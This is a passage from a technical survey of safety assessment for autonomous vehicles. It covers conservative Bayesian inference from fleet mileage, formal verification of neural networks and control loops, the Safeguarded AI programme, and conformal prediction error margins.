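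A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run safely for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. With a prior of 0.92, this gives 95% confidence in another 600 safe vehicle-months. That allowance lasts ten years for the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the allowance lasts more than 15 months. When a fleet grows from nothing at a steady rate, its total mileage grows with the square of time, so an allowance of five times the past mileage lasts only √6 − 1, or 1.45, times as long as the fleet has already run.

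One accident caused by the design proves that the system can fail. Since the assessor said nothing about systems that can fail, the guaranteed confidence then drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this result for early operation, when an accident would be alarming anyway. They say the method is inadequate for a large fleet of city cars, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

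### Can a learned system never fail?

It can be easier to support a claim that a system will never fail than a claim that it fails only once in a billion miles, although the first sounds stronger. Bishop and Bloomfield's paper on conservative claims contrasts two experts. One says that a system is so simple and so thoroughly verified that it may be completely correct, and can point to a proof or a short design as evidence. The other says that a system is too complex to be correct but fails extremely rarely, and has to estimate the rate of failures that nobody has seen.

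A large neural network that finds pedestrians belongs with the second expert, because its developers know that it makes mistakes and can't argue from simplicity. But the claim can be about the whole vehicle, and "never fail" doesn't count failures caused by things like a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness. If a mine truck has a simple monitor that brakes for any fixed obstacle its lidar detects, the network can make mistakes without causing a crash. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of never failing is plausible for such a vehicle in a controlled environment. The geofenced drone is similar.

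They do not make that claim for city cars. Dangerous situations in traffic can be hard to detect and escape, and a car that braked for every possible hazard would be too slow to be useful.

An assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is probably so low that it hardly matters for now. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that a test car has at most one accident per 100 million km. If the test fleet covers a million km, the chance of an accident at that rate is only 1%, so treating the rate as zero makes little difference. The approximation gets worse as the fleet drives further. No accident-free record, however long, can make the prediction better than it would be if the true rate were one per 100 million km, unless the assessor finds other evidence for a lower rate.

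Even a well-founded zero applies only to the system and surroundings the assessor considered. A software update or a new kind of obstacle in the mine requires a new argument.

### When the mix of conditions changes

Most of these calculations give a car a single failure rate, though the real rate depends on where and when it drives. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that using a single rate can make CBI misleading, and illustrates this with an invented example. Five cars of the same model each drive 100 miles through five kinds of operating condition, and none has an accident. Popov starts with a complete prior for the accident rate in each condition, and another for how much of the driving happens in each. The table gives the averages of these priors.

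| Condition | Share of driving, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Miles driven | Share of driving, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.1 |

The estimated accident rate falls in every condition. Yet the overall rate, weighted by each condition's share of the driving, rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles, because the cars met condition 1, the most dangerous, far more often than expected. If the shares had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95. A calculation that uses only the totals, 500 miles and no accidents, can't detect this rise.

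The rise is real only if the test miles reflect how people will use the cars. Engineers often seek out difficult conditions when testing. If they did so here, the 22.8% reflects their test plan, and 1.95 would be the better forecast. Popov's prior for the shares is also equivalent to only 100 miles of driving, so the 500 new miles outweigh it.

Popov then compares the two methods on the claim that the cars have less than one accident per 1,000 miles, which has a prior probability of 2.8%. After the 500 accident-free miles, CBI still gives 2.8%, while the method that tracks conditions gives 2.3%. CBI's result is slightly more optimistic here, but this does not contradict its theorem, because the theorem covers every prior for a single, unchanging rate, and the overall rate in this example changes with the mix of conditions.

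The other half of the criticism concerns accidents. If the cars have two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI's figure falls to about one in 750,000. Popov reports 2.2% for the method that tracks conditions, almost the same as with no accidents. That seems too high, since the distributions in the example give roughly 0.2%. Even compared with 0.2%, CBI is more pessimistic by a factor of about a thousand. The cause is again the floor, set here at one accident per 100,000 miles. In the worst case every good car has exactly that accident rate, and two accidents in 500 miles then make it almost impossible that these are good cars.

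Popov concludes that such extreme results make CBI doubtful for practical use, and repeated the criticism in a 2026 talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The criticism is fair for a method that people might use to run a fleet, but the comparison gives the two methods very different information. The CBI assessor has stated one probability and a floor, while Popov's assessor has stated a complete distribution for every condition. If the CBI assessor can't say more, the extreme figure shows how little one can conclude from that probability once accidents have happened.

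### Tracking each condition separately

Popov's alternative, multivariate Bayesian inference, estimates a separate accident rate for each condition. It requires that the operating domain is divided into distinct conditions and that each mile is logged under the condition it belongs to. The assessor updates each rate using only the miles and accidents in that condition, uses the mileage to update the share of driving in each condition, and combines the rates and shares into an overall rate.

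This makes the evidence easier to reuse. If the cars move to a city with more of condition 1, the assessor can change the shares and see which conditions need further testing. Popov also proposes applying the fleet's accident rates to an individual car's mix of driving. In the example, the first car drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and the fifth drove 45. Using the fleet's updated rates and each car's mileage, the rate comes to about 1.8 accidents per 1,000 miles for the first car and 3.2 for the fifth, though they are the same model.

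However, the assessor again needs complete priors, now one for each condition and one for the mix of conditions. CBI was meant to make such detailed beliefs unnecessary. They matter most in rare conditions, where there are few miles of driving data to correct them. A prior chosen for convenience can introduce as much unnoticed optimism about driving in snow as about driving in general.

Popov also assumes that the rates are independent, so a thousand crash-free miles in rain are no evidence about safety in snow. This is too strict if a single fault can cause crashes in both. Using one overall rate instead treats a mile in any condition as equally good evidence about every condition. Popov accepts that the truth probably lies between these assumptions and suggests modelling the dependence, which would require further judgments from the assessor.

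The developers of CBI had already recognised part of the problem. Bishop and colleagues require the past driving to resemble the future driving, and warn against using summer miles to predict winter safety. The 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues lists testing that deliberately favours difficult conditions as future work. Their two-city theorem, published five years before Popov's paper, allows for a change of surroundings, but it reduces the comparison to a single probability that the new city is no worse, so it can't use the fact that a car has driven a million miles in rain and only a hundred in snow.

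Popov accepts that a single rate may be good enough for a large fleet whose average mix of driving stays stable. A single rate is riskier for a small test fleet, whose few miles may come mostly from easy roads.

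## Proving properties of neural networks and control loops

However far a fleet drives, its record leaves some chance that the system is worse than it looks. A proof can cover every case at once, provided someone can state what the cases are. For a trained network, the claim to prove has the form

for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a safe set S

where N is the network with its weights fixed. Engineers choose X and S. The result involves no probability and does not depend on how the future resembles the past. But it says nothing about inputs outside X, and it can't show that S was the right definition of safe.

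### Bounding the output of three neurons

Suppose a driverless van is approaching a parked lorry. A small network reads the gap d in metres and outputs a speed in metres per second. It has three neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum. The first two also replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

first = max(0, 0.5d − 1)

second = max(0, 0.5d − 11)

speed = first − second

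The claim is that the speed does not exceed 10 for any gap from 0 to 30 metres. Testing a thousand gaps would find no violation, but it would not prove the claim, because infinitely many gaps would remain untested.

Bound propagation calculates the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. When d runs from 0 to 30, 0.5d − 1 runs from −1 to 14, so the first neuron is between 0 and 14. The second is between 0 and 4. The speed is therefore at most 14 − 0 = 14, which does not prove the claim. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's value at a gap of 30 metres with the second neuron's value at a gap of 22 or less.

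Keeping track of how each neuron depends on d gives a better bound. The first neuron never rises above 7d/15, the straight line joining its values at the two ends of the range. The second never falls below 0.5d − 11. The speed is then at most

7d/15 − (0.5d − 11) = 11 − d/30

which is never more than 11. The second neuron also never falls below any fixed fraction of 0.5d − 11, and using 14/15 of it brings the bound down to 10.27.

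Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the range into pieces and bounding each one separately. It is natural to split at 22 metres, where the second neuron switches on. Below 22 metres the second neuron is 0 and the first is at most 10, so the speed is at most 10. Above 22 metres both are on, and the speed is (0.5d − 1) − (0.5d − 11), which is exactly 10, so the claim holds over the whole range.

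In a large network, many neurons could be either on or off within the range. Splitting on fifty of them could produce up to 2^50 pieces, or about 10^15. Verification programs therefore choose their splits carefully and drop a piece as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the claim there. They also search for counterexamples, since a single one disproves the claim. If time runs out before they find a proof or a counterexample, the claim remains undecided.

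### From collision avoidance to photographs

This field became known for verifying the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and their five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. One of the ten standard properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz, Barrett and colleagues first checked these properties in 2017. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

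Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of about two minutes per combination. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for many combinations. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

The competition grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams with 13 programs in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, as in the van example, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

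| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Except for ACAS Xu, the property in each row is that the network gives a picture the same label when its pixels change slightly.

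Size is not the only source of difficulty, since the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 and much harder to verify. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU, and the people who set the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change. Programs that can solve such problems for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, can't necessarily prove everything an engineer might want to know about a network that large.

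### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verification programs have bugs. When two programs disagree, the organisers require a counterexample from the one reporting that a property fails. On this basis they counted one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate's count was largely due to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples.

Wrong proofs are hard to catch when nobody knows the true answer. On the vision transformers, the program ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the winner managed 123. ACT may be better there, but the setters had removed nearly all the pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling finds no violation, which isn't a proof. It gave that result 204 times, and the organisers found only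 two errors.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. The organisers therefore accept counterexamples that miss by less than 0.0001, but do not penalise a program that proved the property. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and PyRAT disproved 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property was both proved and disproved, and neither program lost points.

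One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, a well-known network verifier. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require checkable proofs from every competition entrant. An assurance case that relies on a proof about a network should probably already require that the proof be checkable in this way.

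### Every perturbation inside the set

Proofs about images usually concern an adversary who alters a picture to fool the network. Each pixel has brightness values from 0 to 255, and a typical claim is that the network's label stays the same if no value changes by more than 2. A proof of this claim means that no attack within that limit can work, even if the attacker knows every weight and has unlimited computing power. Testing cannot establish this, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not search well enough.

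The proof offers no protection outside the limit. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than 2, and fog changes nearly all of them. The sets can also be very small. In one group of problems, a robot's camera moves slightly while it identifies objects in a room. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Enlarging the set can require a developer to give up a great deal of ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify, on small photographs in ten categories. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2 labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of them α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay the same. For the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

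These proofs also apply to one picture at a time. A car's camera will capture pictures on the road that no proof covers, so the 66.0% is a statistical estimate of how often a proof would succeed on similar pictures. ACAS Xu is in a better position because it has only five inputs and a single property can cover a whole region of the situations two aircraft might be in.

A set of inputs can be too large as well as too small. In chatbot problems, researchers took different phrasings of a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, converted each into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The network had to classify every point in the box the same way, and it failed for 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of those failures may be at points that no real sentence produces.

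### From one output to a whole journey

To rule out a crash, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the gap between the van and the lorry, and the new gap becomes the network's next input. Safe individual outputs are not enough, because the van never exceeds 10 metres per second but would still hit the lorry if it kept driving at that speed.

Suppose the network chooses a speed once a second and the van holds it until the next choice. Then

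new gap = gap − speed

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible gaps and calculates every gap the van could have one second later, then two seconds later, and so on. The middle column shows the results for a van that starts between 20 and 30 metres away.

| Seconds | Possible gaps | Bounds if gap and speed vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 to 20 m | 10 to 21 m |
| 2 | 6.5 to 11 m | 0.5 to 17 m |
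| 3 | 4.25 to 6.5 m | −7 to 17 m |

The last column shows what happens if the program bounds the gap and the speed separately, ignoring the link between them. Its bounds then include a van that is close to the lorry but still moving at the speed it would have far away. The error grows at every step, and after three seconds the analysis can no longer rule out a crash, although none is possible. Much of the research on reachability looks for ways to describe sets that preserve such links.

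Sasaki (2026) describes a competition for closed loops that complements the one for networks alone. Only four programs took part in 2026.

### Barrier certificates

Reachability covers only as many seconds as someone calculates. A barrier certificate covers all future time. It is a function B that gives each state x a number and meets three conditions, where f(x) is the state one step later under the controller:

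B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The system starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can take it out of that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the van, let a gap of less than 1 metre be unsafe, and try B = 2 − d. At a starting gap of 20 to 30 metres, B is negative, and in every unsafe state it is more than 1. For gaps between 2 and 22 metres the speed is 0.5d − 1, so the new gap is 0.5d + 1 and the new value of B is

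2 − (0.5d + 1) = 0.5 × (2 − d)

This is half the old value, so it is still zero or negative. When the van is more than 22 metres from the lorry, it moves 10 metres and remains at least 12 metres away. All three conditions hold, so the van never comes within 2 metres of the lorry.

When a system moves continuously instead of in steps, engineers can replace the third condition with the requirement that B never increases along the motion:

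∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0

Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇B(x) is the gradient of B. For systems with random disturbances such as wind, a related certificate bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next, then this probability is at most the starting value of B.

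A suitable B is harder to guess for a complicated system than for the van, but developers can train a second network to serve as B and then use a verifier to check the conditions. In 12 problems at the 2026 competition, programs had to determine whether a trained certificate was valid throughout a control system's range of states. Three programs solved all 12. Half of the certificates were invalid, so a trained certificate still needs to be checked.

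These systems had two to six state variables, far fewer than the 150,000 inputs of VGG16. The proofs also apply only to a model of the physics. Another 80 problems were about whether a learned controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable. They represented the drone with a small network trained to imitate its motion. Two programs solved all 80, but the real drone may not be stable if the network imitates it poorly.

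### When the controller depends on a camera

So far we have assumed that the van measures its gap exactly. If a camera estimates the gap and can be wrong by up to e metres, the new gap is at least 0.5d + 1 − 0.5e, and the same reasoning shows that the gap never falls below 2 − e. An error of up to 1 metre is therefore acceptable. But no one can prove that the camera's error stays within 1 metre, because no one can define the set of all pictures of a lorry that is, say, 20 metres away.

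Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They studied a network that guides an aircraft along a runway by using camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They measured how often the network confused one position with another on a representative set of images, rather than verifying the network itself. They then put those error rates into a probabilistic model of the aircraft and calculated the chance that it would leave the runway.

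Here is a smaller version with invented numbers. At each step, when the aircraft is centred, the camera network misreads its position 5% of the time, which steers it off-centre. When the aircraft is off-centre, the network misreads its position 10% of the time, which steers it off the runway. Otherwise, the aircraft returns to the centre. Starting from the centre, the chance of leaving the runway is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% within two steps and about 4.2% within ten.

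The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last. If a patch of tar causes one misreading and stays in view, it may well cause the next. If a second misreading always followed the first, the chance of leaving within two steps would be 5%, ten times the calculated figure. The error rates also come from the images in the data set, so distribution shift affects this method as much as any other.

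In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues instead left the network out of the analysis and calculated which sequences of outputs would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produced them. The van's 1-metre limit is a simple example of such a requirement. These requirements give the network a specification, which it previously lacked. Testers can measure how often the network meets it, and a runtime monitor can check for violations.

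A third option is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. One set of competition problems joins an image generator to a taxiing controller, so the combined network has only four inputs. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two vary the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 problems, proving 59 of the properties. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but camera images of a real runway may differ from all of them.

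### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining different kinds of evidence about one system. Engineers write a contract for each component, stating what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. They can prove a contract, test it in simulation, or assume it. The tool then calculates what follows for the whole system and records which evidence each conclusion depends on.

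The main example is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the one ahead. Three sensors estimate the gap, and the car uses the median. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true gap, the median of all three must be too. For example, if the true gap is 20 metres and the radar reads 20.1, the laser 19.9 and the camera 35, the median is 20.1.

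Both guarantees apply in about 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues proved that the estimate is accurate there and spent all their testing time on the rest. After eight hours of simulation, they could claim with 99.9% confidence that the estimate stays accurate in at least 95.59% of situations. They also assumed, with the same confidence, that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. The chance that either fails is at most the sum of the two:

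1 − (0.0441 + 0.01) = 0.9459

So the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of situations, with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%. A baseline that used the same simulation time but not the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%. Vin and colleagues report that the combined method did better in 15 minutes than the baseline did in eight hours.

A 5% chance of getting too close would be unacceptable on a road, though the true chance may be much lower, since an inaccurate estimate does not always lead to a near miss. The example is valuable for its method, which makes a long list of assumptions explicit. The sensor manufacturers' guarantees must hold, the speedometer must be exact, both cars must stay within set limits on speed and acceleration, and the pieces of evidence must be independent. The result also applies only to the simulator, where the "camera" reading is the true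 distance with random noise added, not the output of a neural network.

The published test counts give reason to check at least one assumption. Outside the guaranteed conditions, the estimate was inaccurate in 197 of 3,643 completed simulations. Counting the situations covered by the proof as passes gives 197 failures in 5,519, or 3.6%. The baseline run sampled all conditions, so its failure rate should have been about the same, but it was 6.1% (220 of 3,594). The two runs may have sampled different mixes of conditions, or the simulated sensors may have broken their guarantees. In the second case, part of the improvement comes from an assumption that was false even in the simulator.

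In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The baseline had 1,752 simulated flights without a failure. The combined method had 1,738 and could also count 1,980 situations in which a proof made simulation unnecessary, more than half of its total of 3,718. At 99.9% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.9, so the bound on the failure rate is 6.9/1,752, or 0.39%, for the baseline and 6.9/3,718, or 0.19%, for the combined method.

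### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of this kind of work, but AI is quickly reducing that labor. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking car by hand. For the drone, which they consider about as complex, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. They don't have to trust Claude Code, because ScenicProver generates each statement to be proved from the contracts, so the AI can't substitute an easier one, and a program called Lean checks each proof and rejects any that are incorrect.

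AI can also write the verifiers. Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main-track problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers. This is strong evidence that AI reduces the effort needed to build such tools. But as the vision transformer problems show, a competition record with no wrong answers can't guarantee that every proof is right, so checkable proofs matter for Vibecheck as well.

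### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious attempt to extend proofs to AI in general is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. It relies on a world model, a specification and a proof certificate. The world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave, and the specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The proof certificate, which a small, trusted program can check, shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The original plan was to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that required such a certificate.

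ARIA (2024) divided the work into three technical areas. In November 2025 the agency dropped one of them, the development of AI systems to produce the models and proofs. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial models would probably soon be able to do the work, so a dedicated research team no longer seemed worth funding. As a first demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

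Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that area into mathematical tools that many AI agents can use at once. Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme set a good precedent by producing formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter.

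Critics reply that modelling the world is harder than proving things about the model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. For example, nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Specifications are just as difficult. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That comparison is counterfactual, so it still requires choosing the right default, and data alone may not settle it.

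Ammann largely accepts that the difficulty lies in specifications and assumptions. According to the thesis, as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these. The programme is therefore funding tools that help experts state what they want and that expose hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the world model. Some of this work requires slow human effort. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while building mathematical models of its supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

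This is a good reply when people can write the specification down. Experts can read and argue about a few pages of firewall rules, but they can't do that with the weights of a network. The reply is much weaker for a car in city traffic, because auditing cannot complete a specification that depends on an undefined word like "pedestrian". The programme gives speed and urgency as its reasons for starting with cybersecurity, but software is also where specifications and models are easiest to get right. Success there would therefore be little evidence that the approach can work on a street.

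## Error bounds and monitors during operation

The van approaching the parked lorry stays safe if its camera misjudges the gap by no more than 1 metre, but nobody can prove that the camera will always be that accurate. But engineers can measure its past errors and use conformal prediction to turn them into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

### From past errors to a safety margin

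Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next three seconds, and its engineers must decide how much room it should leave around the predicted path. They take recordings of 99 pedestrians that they did not use to train the predictor. For each pedestrian, they measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. They then pick the 95th smallest of these 99 errors. If it is 0.8 metres, the car keeps 0.8 metres away from each new pedestrian's predicted position, on top of the clearance it would leave if the prediction were exact.

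The new pedestrian will stay within 0.8 metres of the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. To see why, add the new error to the other 99 and rank all 100. If the new pedestrian is like the others, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of ranking 95th or lower, and then it can't exceed the 95th smallest of the original errors. In general, with n past errors and an allowed miss rate α, engineers pick the error with rank

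k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Errors drawn independently from the same distribution meet this condition. The errors can follow any distribution, and the predictor can be a neural network that nobody understands, but the margin will be wide if the predictor is poor.

The formula also gives the minimum number of past errors engineers need, which is 19 for a 95% bound, 999 for a 99.9% bound, and almost a billion for a bound that fails once in a billion cases. Like test mileage, conformal prediction therefore can't demonstrate very low failure rates in practice.

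### What the 95% leaves out

The 95% is partly an average over the recordings the engineers might have made. The 99 pedestrians they recorded may include unusually few erratic walkers, which would make the margin too small. With a sample of this size, there is a 44% chance that the margin covers less than 95% of pedestrians, and a 2.5% chance that it covers less than 90%.

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction, then set an error margin intended to cover 90% of vehicles. Over 1,000 repetitions, each calibrated on 1,000 vehicles, the standard margin covered 90.1% on average but reached 90% in only 55% of repetitions. Widening the margin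 from 24 metres to about 27 raised coverage to at least 90% in every repetition.

The 95% is also an average over situations. If nine in ten pedestrians are adults, and the margin covers 98% of adults but only 68% of children, it still covers 95% overall. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that a fixed margin tends to be too small for hard cases and too large for easy ones. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every situation without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for children, but they need enough recordings of children, and the car has to recognise which pedestrians are children.

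The guarantee does not hold against an adversary, because someone who wants to make the car stop can look for movements that it predicts badly, and the resulting errors will not resemble the recorded ones. Engineers can restore the guarantee if the attacker's power is limited. For example, if the attacker can shift a pedestrian's position by at most 0.2 metres from where it would otherwise have been, adding 0.2 metres to the margin is enough.

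### When conditions change

Long and colleagues also calibrated the margin on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles, where coverage fell to 66.9%. They then tried wider margins, each based on an assumption about how much the errors could grow.

| Assumed growth in errors | Margin | Turning vehicles covered | Repetitions reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
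| Up to 5 m, with 5% of errors growing by any amount; guaranteed on average | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 66% |
| Up to 8 m; guaranteed for most calibration sets | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 97% |
| Up to 5 m, with 5% of errors growing by any amount; guaranteed for most calibration sets | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |

These methods still depend on an assumption about the new conditions, because engineers have to supply the limit on how much the error can grow. The 8-metre limit was too low, since the error that 90% of vehicles stay below grew by 9.5 metres, from 20.2 to 29.7. The margin worked only because it included extra room for unlucky calibration data. A margin of 30 metres would be useless on most city streets, though a better predictor than constant speed and direction would need a much smaller one.

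It isn't always obvious which changes matter. In the same study, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a margin calibrated on slow traffic covered 99.8% of fast traffic, well above its 90% target, because fast vehicles were easier to predict. The paper's figures imply that a margin calibrated on fast traffic would be too small for slow traffic, although the paper concludes that a change of speed never causes too little coverage.

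If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can reweight the old errors. Suppose snow made up 10% of the calibration data but makes up 50% of the driving in a new city. Each error in snow then counts five times as much as before, and every other error about 0.56 times as much. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) credits this method to Tibshirani and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that it restores the guarantee when the weights are exactly right. The method also requires the errors within each condition to stay the same, so it would not help if snow in the new city were much heavier.

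The car can also keep adjusting its margin during operation. In a simple version for a 95% target, it widens the margin by 19 centimetres after each miss and narrows it by 1 centimetre after each success. These changes cancel out only when one prediction in 20 misses, so over time the miss rate settles near 5%, even if conditions change. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses a more elaborate rule of this type for robots in crowds. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so predictions could miss far more than 5% of the time during the first snowstorm, offset by fewer misses in clear weather.

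Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to adapt the margin before the misses happen. Their simulated car shares a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. It measures how fast the others move sideways, and a generative model then produces synthetic prediction errors typical of that speed. The car calibrates its margin on those errors and adds a correction for the difference between synthetic and real ones.

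Rahaman and colleagues tested this in ten environments increasingly different from the original data. When the car followed its first plan without updating it, a margin based only on the original data led to frequent safety violations, and one based on synthetic errors without the correction led to some. With the correction, the margin met its 90% target in all ten environments. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors raised the planning time from about 42 milliseconds to under half a second. They consider this fast enough for real-time use, though their simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second.

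### When people react to the car

The margin a car keeps around pedestrians can change how they behave. Suppose engineers calibrate a car while it passes pedestrians at a wide distance. The prediction errors are small, so the engineers reduce the margin. The car then drives closer to people, who step aside or hesitate, and the errors measured during calibration no longer represent the errors the car makes now.

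*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. The pedestrian almost never stayed within a fixed margin of about 0.54 metres around the predicted position, so the 90% guarantee no longer held. Leaving the margin does not necessarily mean being hit, because the pedestrian moves away from the car. The paper's method settled on a margin of about 0.78 metres and met its 90% target throughout.

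The method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, measures the errors, and then narrows the margin only part of the way:

new margin = (measured error + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

Here κ is the most that the errors can grow for each metre of change in the margin. In a test with simulated drones, the margin started at 8 metres, the measured error was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the new margin was 3.82 metres. This reduction of 4.18 metres could increase the errors by up to 0.6 × 4.18, or 2.51 metres, for a total of 3.82 metres, so the new margin is just wide enough. By the fifth round the margin was about 1 metre.

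The value of κ is the weak point, because the proof assumes that people respond gradually to changes in the car's plan. A pedestrian who walks until the car is 3 metres away and then runs would violate that assumption. The drone test was also fairly easy. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, and none of the methods compared caused a collision.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, describe a similar process of repeated calibration and work out when it converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a correction for when several agents update their margins. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead simulates how people would react to each plan and calibrates on the simulated reactions, so its guarantee depends on how closely those reactions match real ones.

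All these planners need enough room to keep their margins, and in a dense crowd there may be no path that allows it. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) caps the margins, which gives up the guarantee, and coverage sometimes fell below the 90% target in unfamiliar scenes. The alternative is to let a simpler system take over from the planner.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

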